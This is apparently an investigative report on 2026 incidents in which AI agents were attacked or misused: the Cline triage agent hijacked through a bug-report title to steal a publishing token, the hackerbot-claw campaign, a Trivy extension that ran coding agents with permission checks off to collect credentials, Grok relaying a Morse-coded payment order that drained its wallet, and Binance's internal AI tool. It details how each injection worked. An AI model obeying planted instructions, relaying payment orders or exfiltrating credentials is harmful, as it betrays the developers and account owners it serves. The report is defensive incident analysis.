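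Two reports from the autumn are less detailed. *公式拡張に裏口が紛れ込むと、IDEはそのまま踏み台になる* (claudenewsjp, 2026) summarises a Phorion advisory about a backdoor in the official Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace. The backdoor was meant to give an outsider lasting remote access to the developer's computer, although a missing permission could make one step fail on a Mac. On 30 November, *Fake Claude Code Plugins Are Stealing Passwords and GitHub Credentials* (Gizchina, 2026) described fake skills and plugins that spread a Windows password stealer, in a campaign involving 487 GitHub repositories, a figure that does not measure the number of victims.

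### What registries and agent makers changed

OpenClaw's developers admitted in February that they could not keep up with the skills people submitted, according to ThaiCERT. ClawHub then partnered with VirusTotal, Digital Applied reports. Scanning should catch known malware, but it works less well on a text file that sends the agent to a web page. Hoppe describes a June 2026 demonstration in which a security firm got a harmless-looking skill past every check in popular marketplaces and then changed the content at its link.

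npm introduced staged publishing in May 2026, which lets a package's maintainers approve a new version before it becomes public. This should help against worms that publish with stolen tokens. Expert Insights notes that it would not have stopped TrapDoor, whose attackers owned their packages and could have approved the releases themselves.

Signed records of where a project built its code have also become less reassuring. In 2025, the Nx team spotted the fake versions partly because they lacked these records. But ChainDrop included code to publish through one project's real build pipeline, which would have given the infected version a valid record. Unit 42 did not see that code run.

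After the Plugin4Shell report, Anthropic and OpenAI began checking that an installed plugin is the version a marketplace reviewed. This check does not help if the reviewed version was malicious, or if malware on the computer writes to the agent's settings directly.

Microsoft's advice after ChainDrop includes a simpler measure, an npm setting that blocks any package version younger than a chosen age. Security companies often find malicious packages within minutes or hours of their release, so even a one-day wait would avoid many of them.

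## The Cline compromise and attacks on AI agents in build pipelines, February 2026

The Amazon Q and Nx attackers got in through faulty build pipelines and used AI agents only afterwards, on developers' own computers. In early 2026, attackers also targeted AI agents that run inside build pipelines.

On 17 February 2026, an attacker published an unauthorised version of the command-line tool for Cline, an open-source coding agent, that installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the computers of people who downloaded it. The attacker probably got the publishing token by putting instructions to Cline's AI helper in the title of a bug report, but no published log records the decisive steps. Ten days later, an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking the build pipelines of Microsoft, Datadog and other well-known projects. Its successful attacks exploited ordinary flaws, and the AI agents it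 tried to manipulate refused.

### Why projects let an AI agent sort bug reports

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an "issue", a public post that reports a bug or asks for a feature. Popular projects get many issues, and someone has to spot duplicates, ask for missing details and pass each one to the right person. Programmers call this triage, and a language model can do much of it. Security researcher Adnan Khan, who found the flaw in Cline's set-up, writes in *Clinejection* (2026) that the project wanted an automatic first response to save its maintainers work. Agents like this are common. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, count more than 10,000 public workflows that use Anthropic's tool for running Claude on GitHub, though not all of them do triage.

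A triage agent has to read text from strangers, and it runs inside the project's build pipeline. If it can also run commands, an outsider may be able to run a program in the pipeline just by writing an instruction in a bug report. Previously, outsiders had to submit code or take over a maintainer's account to attack a pipeline.

Cline's agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, started whenever anyone opened an issue. The issue's title went straight into the model's instructions, and the agent could run commands. Cline had restricted it to reading the project's code and writing to issues. However, the agent shared a cache (files saved to speed up later runs) with the pipeline that published a test version of Cline every night. That pipeline held the tokens for publishing to npm and two editor-extension marketplaces.

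An attacker who controlled the agent could therefore plant altered files in the cache, wait for the nightly pipeline to load them, and copy the tokens. With these tokens, the attacker could publish Cline's normal versions as well as its test versions. When Khan tried the first step on a copy of the repository, Claude ran his code in every test.

### From the first warning to the unauthorised release

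Most of the dates below come from Khan's account. The release times come from *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) and Cline's letters to Khan. Michael Bargury, who had reconstructed the Amazon Q attack, found the 28 January event in GH Archive and described it in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026).

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the AI triage agent. |
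| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately, through GitHub and by email. |
| 2 January | Khan tests the attack on a copy of the repository, which is visible to the public. |
| 8 and 18 January | Khan writes to a Cline developer and to the chief executive, and gets no reply. |
| 28 January | An account called glthub-actions opens an issue in Cline's real repository, with instructions for the agent in its title. |
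| 31 January to 3 February | Several nightly release runs fail in an unusual way. |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings. Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials. |
| 10 February | An anonymous person emails Khan, claiming to hold working Cline credentials. |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced every publishing credential. |
| 17 February, 11:26 | Somebody publishes version 2.3.0 on npm. |
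| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0. |

Cline left the private report unanswered for 39 days, then fixed the problem within half an hour of the public one. It later admitted to Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

### Which steps the records show

The evidence is much stronger for some steps of the attack than for others, but many reports present the whole sequence, from the issue title to the stolen token, as established fact.

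| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider wrote instructions to the agent in an issue title | GH Archive preserved the title and the time | Logged |
| The outsider copied Khan's test | The wording was very similar, and Khan's test copy was public | Likely inference |
| Claude followed the instructions | Khan's tests on his own copy | Inference |
| Somebody tampered with the cache | The failed nightly runs left a trace typical of a tool that Khan had published | Logged failures, with Khan's interpretation |
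| The tampering exposed the npm token | The anonymous claim of 10 February | Inference |
| Somebody used an exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 | npm's record of the release, and Cline's statement | Logged |
| One person did all of this | None | Unknown |

Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains how an attacker could have used an issue title to obtain the tokens, but does not report any log evidence that someone did. Khan, writing before the unauthorised release, thought that someone had tampered with the cache. He called the triage agent the most obvious way in, but said it was unclear whether the attacker had used it.

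Bargury's report makes the strongest claim, stating with high confidence that glthub-actions compromised the credentials with that issue and later published the npm release. He investigated with Raptor, an AI tool that runs on Claude Code, and made the sessions public. In mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), however, Raptor rates its confidence that glthub-actions published the release as low, because it found no direct evidence. It also gave medium confidence to the theory that Khan himself ran the attacking account, until Khan denied this on X. Bargury's first post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, had already called the issue the "confirmed" entry point.

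Prompt injection is still the best explanation for the theft. Someone tried it on the real agent, and signs of tampering appeared in the nightly pipeline three days later. An anonymous person then claimed to have the credentials, and the npm token worked. An unrelated leak of the same token in the same few weeks seems unlikely. It is less certain that glthub-actions was responsible for all of it, since anyone who saw the issue could have repeated the injection.

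If this explanation is right, a deployed AI agent followed instructions a stranger had planted and helped them steal a valuable credential. None of the searches for hidden instructions on web pages found such a case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* is suitably cautious, saying that an unknown actor "reportedly exploited" the triage agent.

### How the stolen token stayed valid

Cline replaced its tokens for the two extension marketplaces, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. According to Cline, it then checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed none active, but the exposed token did not appear there.

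The anonymous email of 10 February gave Cline a second chance to catch the mistake. Khan passed it on, and Cline replied that it had revoked all the old tokens. It also said it had compared every release since 21 December, including 41 on npm, with its source code and found nothing unauthorised. That audit could show that nobody had used a stolen token yet, but it could not rule out that someone still had one. Trying the old token to see whether npm rejected it would have been a better test.

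grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* states that Cline discovered the error on 11 February and replaced the credentials again. Cline's letters to Khan contradict this. On 11 February it told him that the replacement was complete, and it corrected itself only after the release of 17 February.

Accounts also differ on how Cline normally published to npm. Likhith writes that all earlier legitimate releases used "trusted publishing", in which the build pipeline proves its identity each time instead of using a stored token. But The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cline added support for this method after the attack. Both could be partly right, because Khan found that the nightly npm releases used a stored token. Trusted publishing offers little protection while an old token can still publish the same package.

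The unauthorised release stood out because it came from an ordinary user account and lacked the signed build record that Cline's releases usually carried. The fake versions of Nx had also lacked such a record. StepSecurity, the company Likhith writes for, flagged the Cline release 14 minutes after publication, but it remained the newest version for almost eight hours.

### What the harmless payload says about harm

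The only change in version 2.3.0 was an added install script that also installed OpenClaw, the personal AI agent whose skill marketplace attackers had flooded a few weeks earlier. Cline calls the payload benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project. The OSV database lists the release twice, as an unauthorised publication in *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) and as malicious code in *MAL-2026-1380* (2026). Both descriptions are defensible, because OpenClaw is not malware but people who wanted a coding tool had not agreed to install a different agent with broad access to their computer.

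Likhith considers OpenClaw a particularly dangerous payload because it can run permanently in the background, execute commands and read stored credentials. He also points to a serious flaw that let attackers take control of older versions, but it probably did not matter here because OpenClaw's developers had fixed it in January and the script installed the latest version. He reports no case of anyone using the installed copies to take over a machine.

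Likhith's figure of about 4,000 downloads is in line with the tool's normal traffic. Socket, whose report the AI Incident Database reproduces in part, puts that traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, or roughly 4,300 in eight hours. Some of the downloads would have been automated, so grith's "4,000 developer machines" is a guess. There is some independent evidence that the script worked on real computers. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News.

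Nobody has reported stolen data or money. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rates the overall impact as low. The known harm is a stolen credential, unwanted software on an unknown number of computers, and the cleanup work.

The damage was small because of what the attacker chose to publish. The attacker could have used the same token to send a credential stealer, like the one in the Nx attack, to the same computers. The potential damage was greater before 9 February, while the tokens for the extension marketplaces still worked. Cline had passed five million installations across editors, many of which update their extensions automatically. The company says the attack never affected its extensions.

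Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward, and that the release was probably a demonstration. The day before the Cline issue, glthub-actions had tried a different attack on a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic, which had invited such attempts. (His report calls this a second compromise, although the transcript of his investigation finds no evidence that it succeeded.)

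The harmless payload fits this theory, but the attacker's other behaviour fits it less well. The attacker's account name imitated that of GitHub's automation account, with a lower-case L in place of the "i". The attacker retitled the issue "user error" within minutes. The files that the instruction would have made Claude download have disappeared, so it is hard to check what they did. Whoever published version 2.3.0 put software on strangers' computers without asking, and has not come forward to explain it as research. The incident therefore counts as an attack in the wild, even if the motive was to prove a point.

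### Whether publication helped the attacker

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan published it. On that timeline, the case looks like a familiar problem with public disclosure, in which criminals use a researcher's description of a flaw before users are safe.

The attacker almost certainly had the token before Khan's article was published. GH Archive has a record of the injected issue from 12 days before the article. Cline removed the triage agent on the day of publication, so by 17 February it could no longer be exploited. A reader of the article would have had half an hour to take over the agent, and would then have needed the nightly pipeline to load the altered files before Cline fixed that too.

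The article may have prevented something worse, because it led Cline to replace the marketplace tokens. Those would otherwise have been as useful to the attacker as the npm token.

Khan's earlier testing probably helped the attacker. He tested on a copy of Cline's repository to avoid interfering with the real one, but he confirmed to Bargury that the copy had been public until recently. Anyone watching his GitHub activity could have read the test instructions from 2 January onwards. The signs of tampering in the nightly pipeline also matched Cacheract, a tool Khan had released to demonstrate this kind of attack. But he notes that the security company Aikido had publicly described the same mistake in other projects' AI workflows, so an attacker could have found Cline's without him.

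The Nx attack similarly came within days of someone pointing out that project's flaw on X. In both cases, attackers could learn of a weakness before the maintainers had fully dealt with it. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping their test repositories private, as Bargury's notes recommend. But keeping the flaw secret would not have protected Cline's users, because the company fixed it only after Khan made it public.

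### hackerbot-claw

The GitHub account hackerbot-claw appeared on 20 February 2026. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations, but received none. Between 27 February and 2 March it opened 16 pull requests and two issues, according to Hamsen and colleagues, who work for Datadog, one of the companies it attacked.

The main account of the campaign, Sharma's *hackerbot-claw* (2026), describes seven targets. The bot attacked six of them through ordinary flaws in build pipelines. Some pipelines ran code from a stranger's pull request with the project's own permissions. Others inserted a file or branch name into a command, much as the Nx pipeline had done with titles. In a 1 March advisory, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, Robinson (2026) attributes the attacks to such common misconfigurations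 and recommends conventional fixes, such as giving each workflow only the permissions it needs.

| Target | What the attack used | Did the attacker's code run? |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular list of Go software | Code that an automatic check ran | Yes, and it took an access token |
| Akri, a cloud-computing project | A script that the pipeline ran | Yes |
| Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security | Part of an automatic check | Yes, and the attacker took over the repository |
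| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | A file name | Yes |
| Microsoft's AI Discovery Agent | A branch name | Probably |
| RustPython, a version of the Python language | A branch name | Only partly |
| Ambient Code's platform | Instructions for Claude | No |

Sharma's article gives three totals for the successful attacks: at least four, five and at least six. Sharma does not explain the differences, but the article appears to have grown as new attacks came to light. The table accounts for all three totals. Four cases are confirmed if Datadog's is included, though Sharma could only call that one likely. Adding Microsoft's case brings the total to five. A step that should have taken milliseconds in that case took more than two and a half minutes, which suggests that the attacker's code was running, but *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) treats the case as unconfirmed. The total is six if RustPython's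 case counts as a partial success. Its pipeline began to evaluate the hidden command, but an encoding error stopped the main program from downloading.

Four is the safest number. Sharma's "5 out of 7 targets were compromised" is reasonable as an estimate.

Datadog's retrospective is the best evidence about any single target, because the company had the logs and admits that the attack worked. Its AI system for reviewing code changes flagged the first pull request within seconds. The attack in that request failed, but a second one 18 minutes later ran, and the attacker added a harmless change on a separate branch. Datadog's rules prevented changes to the main branch, and the company found that no critical secrets had been at risk. It had fixed the workflow about 11 hours after the first attempt. (Sharma gives nine hours and Cohen more than twelve.)

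The damage at Trivy was far worse. The attacker stole a token with broad rights over Aqua Security's projects, made the repository private and deleted 97 published releases, according to Cohen. They also published a malicious version of Trivy's editor extension. When a developer opened a project, the extension tried to start five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with their permission checks switched off, and prompted them to collect and send out credentials. The Nx attackers had used AI tools in much the same way.

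Cohen writes that the extension turned developers' AI tools into "credential-stealing accomplices", but he identifies no developer who lost anything this way. One version of the instructions told the agents to upload what they found to a new repository with a specific name, and no public repository with that name has been found. Cohen suggests that nobody installed this version or that the data was sent another way. The agents may also have refused. Cohen claims that agents carry out such requests when their permission checks are off, but in the Nx attack Claude declined almost a quarter of the time with its checks off.

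### Whose AI was attacking

Most of this campaign was AI-assisted crime, in which the attacker used their own AI system against pipelines that mostly contained no AI. Those successes are therefore little evidence of whether deployed agents are easy to manipulate.

The bot was also probably less autonomous than it claimed. Sharma and Robinson both call the campaign autonomous, but Cohen examined the account's public records and found signs of both automation and human control. The bot could send its first change 11 seconds after copying a repository, faster than a person could have written one. But someone had started ten of its 69 recorded workflow runs by hand, in four sessions that look like a person's working hours. Cohen concludes that a human chose the targets and made the main decisions, while a language model wrote and submitted the attacks. This seems more likely than full autonomy,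 because the main evidence for full autonomy is the account's description of itself.

### The attempts to manipulate Claude

hackerbot-claw tried to manipulate other people's AI agents four times, in two projects, and failed each time. The attempts against Ambient Code are the better known. That project used Claude to review pull requests, and on 28 February the bot submitted one that replaced the project's instructions for Claude with its own. They told Claude to change a file, save the change to the project and post a false approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the attack and began its review with a warning to the maintainers. Twelve minutes later the bot tried again, presenting similar demands as a project policy, and Claude refused again.

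The day before, the bot had opened two issues in another Datadog repository, where Claude assigns incoming reports to teams. Hamsen and colleagues show that the issues contained instructions for Claude to label every open issue, alter the list of people who approve changes, and write a short story about hackerbot-claw, though Cohen took them for decoys. Claude noted the attempted manipulation both times and continued its work.

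The evidence for these refusals is unusually good because the pipelines' records contain Claude's own responses. They show that the planted text reached a working agent, which did not follow it. Much less is known about the effect of most hidden text in papers, résumés or malware.

Datadog's restrictions limited the damage after an attack had succeeded. Sharma overlooks them in concluding that Claude's detection was "the only defense that held". Ambient Code also had a second protection, because its workflow allowed Claude only to read pull requests and issues and to post comments. If the attack had fooled Claude, Claude could have posted the false approval but could not have changed the code.

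Ambient Code and Cline both used a setting that lets any GitHub user start the agent. Anthropic's documentation warns that this is a significant security risk, according to Sharma. Claude refused the attacker's instructions at Ambient Code but probably followed them at Cline. The two projects used different models, and the attackers' instructions were also worded differently. hackerbot-claw openly told its targets to abandon their instructions or vandalise a project, whereas the title of the Cline issue presented the attacker's code as a routine step in handling the report. No published test has determined whether the model or the wording explains the different outcomes.

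Four refusals are too few to show that an agent is safe. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's own tests, in which an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against the older Sonnet 4.5. Against the smaller Haiku 4.5, the chance was 58.4% within ten attempts, which anyone could make by opening ten issues.

They therefore advise projects to plan for the agent being fooled. In their example of a safer workflow, Claude can only read one file and write one word, which sorts a pull request into one of three categories. A script rejects any other answer, and the GitHub token that can change labels is available only in a later step that Claude does not control. An attacker who completely deceived Claude could only cause a pull request to be mislabeled.

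## The Grok and Bankr wallet theft, May 2026

On 4 May 2026, an attacker used a coded message on the social network X to steal roughly $150,000 to $200,000 in cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok decoded the message and posted the result, a payment order. Bankr, an AI trading agent that takes orders from posts on X, carried it out. Researchers have also found payment instructions for AI agents on web pages, but those have no known victims.

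Crowdfund Insider's *DeFi and Crypto Ecosystem Faces Considerable Threats from Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls this the first documented case of a prompt injection draining a live wallet. Most of the attacks on developers used ordinary code to steal, but this theft depended on the AI systems, because an order from the attacker's own account could only have spent the attacker's money.

### How Grok came to have a wallet

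Cryptocurrency tokens are entries on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read. A wallet's owner normally approves each payment with a secret code called a private key. Bankr users instead write what they want in plain language, either privately or by tagging Bankrbot in a public post, and Bankr makes the trade or payment.

*From Terminal to Timeline* (2025), a case study by Bankr's wallet supplier, Privy, explains that anyone who interacts with Bankrbot on X immediately gets a wallet tied to their X account. The wallet is managed on a server, and Bankr can make transactions from it on the user's behalf, so a post from the account can authorize a transaction. This is reasonable for people who write their own posts, but Grok's account replies to strangers who tag it, which gives them a large influence on what it posts.

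Grok's wallet dates from March 2025. According to Privy, someone asked Grok about tokens on Base, the blockchain where Bankr was launching tokens. Grok's answer led Bankr to create a wallet for Grok and launch a token, DebtReliefBot (DRB). The token's creator receives a share of the fees from every trade. *Grok's Million Dollar Moment is Loading*, mleejr's enthusiastic account of the launch, reported that Grok's wallet had earned nearly a million dollars in under a month.

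Neither account of the 2025 episode describes a hidden instruction or a theft, so there is no evidence of prompt injection. Someone publicly asked Grok a question, and Grok answered. But even then, Bankr treated another AI system's reply as an order, and neither account mentions anyone at xAI deciding that Grok should launch a token.

In the same article, mleejr warned that only the login details of Grok's X account protected the wallet, and asked whether xAI would keep the account secure. The thief in 2026 did not need those details, because getting Grok to post the right words was enough.

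### From a coded message to a payment

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives the fullest account of the theft. The attacker posted a message in Morse code for Grok to decode. Grok reportedly replied with the plain English version, which tagged Bankrbot and contained a request to send tokens. Bankr treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker's address.

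The attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes of the transfer.

The evidence varies a lot from one part of this story to another.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's wallet sent 3 billion DRB to an outside address | The public ledger, and Bankrbot's own post about the transfer | Conclusive |
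| Bankr acted on a post by Grok | Bankr's explanation, which admits that a safeguard was missing | Strong |
| Grok was decoding a stranger's message | Posts on X from around the time, but not the original message | Good, though nobody can check the wording |
| A membership token in the wallet made the transfer possible | Conflicting accounts of what the token did | Unresolved |
| The DRB was worth $150,000 to $200,000 | Market prices | Good as a range |
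| About 80% of the money came back | A statement by Bankr's founder | Fairly good |

The loss of the original message matters because accounts differ on what the attacker asked Grok to do. In CryptoSlate's account, Grok only decoded text that contained a payment order. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says that the user allegedly asked Grok to both translate the message and relay it to Bankrbot. If Grok only translated the message, it did an ordinary task and did not need to follow the decoded instruction itself. If it agreed to relay the message, it followed a stranger's request to send a payment order to another agent. xAI could probably settle the question from Grok's records, but neither CryptoSlate nor BeInCrypto reports a reply from the company.

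The attacker's reason for using Morse code is also unclear. Rivera Campos (2026), in *How Grok got prompt-injected*, writes that it made the instruction look harmless to Grok's safety layer. She works for Giskard, which sells tests for this kind of weakness, and her article does not show that Grok would have refused the same request in plain English. The attacker may have used Morse code simply because a translation request gives a chatbot an innocent reason to write out somebody else's sentence.

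### The disputed membership token

Many reports add an earlier step, in which the attacker gave Grok's wallet a Bankr Club membership token, an NFT (a unique digital item that one wallet can send to another). BeInCrypto reports that the gift activated the agent's full transfer capabilities, and Rivera Campos writes that it let Grok bypass the standard transfer limits. CryptoSlate says only that the attacker "identified" such a token in the wallet beforehand. It adds that the token reportedly expanded the wallet's privileges but doesn't explain the whole incident.

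The ledger can show whether the token arrived and who sent it, but not how Bankr's software responded. Some of the reporting also seems to be based on commentary. John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* credits the explanation to a user on X. The best support for that explanation is a statement attributed to Bankrbot that a gifted Club membership "facilitated" the attack, which *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* quotes second-hand from the press.

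Descriptions of the Club suggest that its NFT did not give holders extra power to transfer money. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, lists unlimited requests, lower fees and faster responses on X among the benefits of membership, but no such power. A Bankr help page states that the original Club NFTs are only collectibles and do not confer membership, though Bankr may have changed that rule, or the page, because of the theft.

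The two sides' claims may be compatible. The same help page says that using Bankr requires either a Club subscription or prepaid credits. If a similar rule applied in early May, and if the old NFTs still counted, the gift could have switched on the service for Grok's account without giving it any special privilege. That would still have been a serious design flaw, because a stranger could have expanded what a wallet could do by sending it an NFT.

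### The value of the tokens and the return of the money

CryptoSlate values the stolen DRB at $155,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto gives roughly $150,000 in its headline and $174,000 at the time of the transfer, and the AI Incident Database gives about $200,000. Each figure is a market price multiplied by the number of tokens. The attacker may have received less, because selling so many tokens at once can lower the price. Rivera Campos reports that the sale did make the price swing.

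Bankr's founder, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said that 80% of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the other 20% with the DRB community. At the reported values, the missing 20% is worth about $30,000 to $40,000. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some DRB as an informal "bug bounty", or reward for finding the flaw.

According to BeInCrypto, the DRB Task Force, a group connected with the token, rejected the bug-bounty story and called the case outright theft. It said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained the attacker's personal details. The Task Force's version fits the attacker's behaviour better, because someone who wanted to report a flaw would have had no reason to sell the tokens and vanish. The OECD's AI-written entry describes a significant financial loss without mentioning that most of the money came back.

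### Which system failed

Bankr said in its statement that a prompt-injection exploit "got grok to issue a transfer instruction to Bankr". It also said that it doesn't hold the wallet's keys or have custody of the wallet, and that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet. 0xDeployer said nobody at xAI administered the wallet.

This explanation is accurate but incomplete, and it attributes the mistake mainly to Grok. Grok did publish a payment order at a stranger's request. The wallet had been public knowledge for more than a year, so xAI could have stopped Grok from tagging Bankrbot. But translating a message is an ordinary task, and the resulting sentence was harmless until another company's software treated it as a command. xAI can't predict what every service on X will do with Grok's posts.

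Bankr made the more serious mistake by treating a post from an account as proof that the account's owner wanted to make the payment. The attacker had no authority over Grok's wallet, but Grok's account did, and Grok repeated the attacker's words. Checking the sender more carefully would not have helped, because the post did come from Grok's account. Computer scientists call a program a "confused deputy" when, like Grok, it has authority that an outsider lacks and the outsider gets it to use that authority for them.

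Bankr also knew about the danger. 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of its agent had ignored Grok's replies so that one language model couldn't inject instructions into another, but that the developers left this protection out when they rewrote the agent. That admission is the strongest reason to hold Bankr mainly responsible.

The same kind of failure could occur wherever a system accepts an AI's output as permission. For example, hackerbot-claw told Claude to post a false approval of a code change. Claude refused, and the approval would have been dangerous only if a person or program had relied on it. But a project that lets an AI reviewer's approval trigger a release depends on the AI refusing every such instruction.

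After the theft, Bankr put a stricter block on Grok's account. That closes this route, but Bankr markets its service to AI agents with the promise that "every agent gets a wallet", and any other agent that posts replies to strangers could have the same weakness. Bankr also lets account owners turn off orders from X replies. This is a better fix for an account run by an AI, but it requires somebody to manage the account, and nobody seems to have been managing Grok's wallet.

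### Checking the payment instead of the conversation

CryptoSlate argues that ordinary code outside the language model should approve or block each payment by checking the recipient, the amount and the user's confirmation. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) applies a similar idea to judging whether an agent has broken its operator's promises. The operator registers a spending cap or a list of allowed recipients in advance, and a checker compares the recorded payment with those terms. The result depends only on the payment, so it is the same whether the attacker used Morse code or a plain request.

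The paper's other example is an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which sent a stranger its entire holding of about 52 million tokens. The stranger had asked for about $320, and the operator estimated the tokens' value at $450,000. The operator's side attributed this to an error rather than an attack, but the same spending cap would have caught both payments. This is an advantage over detecting malicious text, which requires the defender to recognise each new disguise. The cap needs a reliable record of who received the money and how much, which is easier to get from a blockchain than from many other agent tools.

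Bankr now has limits of this kind. Its *Protecting Your Account* page lists a default maximum of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours, so the Grok transfer was at least 300 times the limit. The page does not say when these limits took effect. If they already applied in early May, something must have lifted them for Grok's wallet, which would support the claims about the membership token. The list of permitted recipients is off by default, so a thief who found another way to give orders could still take up to $500 a day until somebody noticed.

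### The 14 wallets later in May

In another breach later that month, an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that the company halted transactions and promised to repay the affected users in full while it investigated. In the Grok case, however, the attacker returned the money that was recovered.

There is no good evidence that this breach involved prompt injection. QuillAudits' *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026), a newsletter from a company that audits cryptocurrency software, lists a $170,000 loss at Bankr among May thefts through compromised keys. It does not identify the incident. The amount is close to the value of Grok's tokens, but the cause fits the 14-wallet breach better because the thief in the Grok case didn't need a key. If QuillAudits meant the Grok theft, the cause it lists contradicts Bankr's explanation,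 and the cause of the 14-wallet breach remains unknown.

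## The internal AI tool in the Binance theft, October 2026

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges. Five days later, Binance reported that the intruders had used one of its internal AI tools to get from one engineer's computer to the systems of two other developers.

Grok published the payment order that emptied its wallet, so its part in that theft is fairly clear. It is not known whether Binance's AI system made any mistake. The intruders may have deceived it, or it may have worked normally for whoever was using an employee's account.

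### Five months of preparation

Binance published its first incident report on 3 November. The table follows the sequence Constantin (2026) describes in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

| Date | What happened | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team finds a developer tool through a search engine and downloads it. Attackers have tampered with it. | None |
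| September | A second engineer, who is looking for a new job, downloads a coding test from a fake employer. It contains malware. | None |
| 20 October | The attackers use the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of systems used by two wallet developers. | The tool helps them reach the two developers' systems |
| 29 October | The attackers use stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs payments. | None |

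Binance caught the June infection, replaced the engineer's computer and reset his credentials. But the attackers had already learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were, which probably helped them choose their next target.

Someone posing as the project director of an invented company approached the second engineer on a recruitment platform. The attackers interviewed him several times, once by video with a pretend chief executive, and then asked him to download the test. He did so on his work computer, according to *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı*, in which Turkey's state-run news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, describes the incident report in detail.

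The last step went through Binance's signing service, which supplies the private-key signature needed for each payment from a wallet. An exchange keeps part of its cryptocurrency in "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw quickly. Within four minutes, the attackers had moved 233.46 million XRP out of five hot wallets. Anadolu Ajansı reports that they also took about 970,500 SOL, 44.2 million OP and 18,270 bitcoin.

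They then used the signing service to give themselves partial control of a hot wallet on Ethereum, another blockchain. Binance noticed the unusual transfers and suspended withdrawals, but this did not stop all of the theft because the new permissions worked independently of the normal withdrawal system.

Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. This is consistent with the later account, because the attackers did not need the keys if they could get the service to sign for them.

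### What is known about the tool

Binance's statement of 30 October does not mention AI. It suggests that the attack may have involved the laptop of one DevOps engineer, someone who maintains the systems that build and run a company's software. The incident report four days later is the first to mention the AI tool. Binance had described its October findings as initial, so the later mention of the tool is not suspicious in itself.

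Few details about the tool are public. The attackers used this internal Binance tool together with the second engineer's computer, which suggests that he or his computer had access to it. The tool helped them take control of systems belonging to two people who worked on wallets. By 3 November, Binance had rebuilt the tool and its access controls, according to Anadolu Ajansı. It had also rebuilt the affected wallet system in a new environment, replaced the affected devices and disabled the engineers' credentials and access keys.

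Neither Constantin nor Anadolu Ajansı names the tool or the model behind it. They also do not say what Binance's staff used it for, how many had access, which systems it could reach or whether it could run commands. Binance said it was withholding some technical details to keep criminals from using them to plan new attacks. That is reasonable for a signing service that holds billions of dollars, but it is less clear why this precaution should prevent Binance from disclosing whether the tool had followed a hidden instruction.

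Some coverage gives the tool a larger role than the sequence of events supports. Constantin begins by writing that the hackers used it to take control of the exchange's wallets, but her chronology connects it only to the two developers' systems, nine days before the theft. According to a summary attached to Betz (2026), *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist*, a compromised computer and the AI tool "allegedly enabled" the theft.

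The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, attributes the theft to a different use of AI. Vibe coding means having an AI system write software from a plain description, often without checking the code closely. The term may fairly describe the tool's normal purpose, but the attackers' two initial break-ins came from a tampered download and a fake job test.

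Makhana Mornings' *Binance incident report* (2026) points out that Binance's account does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft.

### Whether the attackers deceived the model

The table lists four hypothetical ways an internal AI tool could help an intruder reach other employees' systems. The public accounts do not show which of these, if any, happened.

| What the attackers may have done | Was the model deceived? | What would have helped most |
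|---|---|---|
| Asked the tool questions from the engineer's account, and used the answers to get into the other systems | Only about who was asking | Limiting what the tool can look up for each employee |
| Ordered the tool to act on systems it could already reach | Only about who was asking | Giving the tool no more access than the person using it |
| Planted instructions in material that the tool read while working for the two developers | Yes, by prompt injection | Restricting what the tool can do after reading shared material |
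| Changed the tool's own software or settings | Not necessarily | Protecting the tool like any other software that many employees trust |

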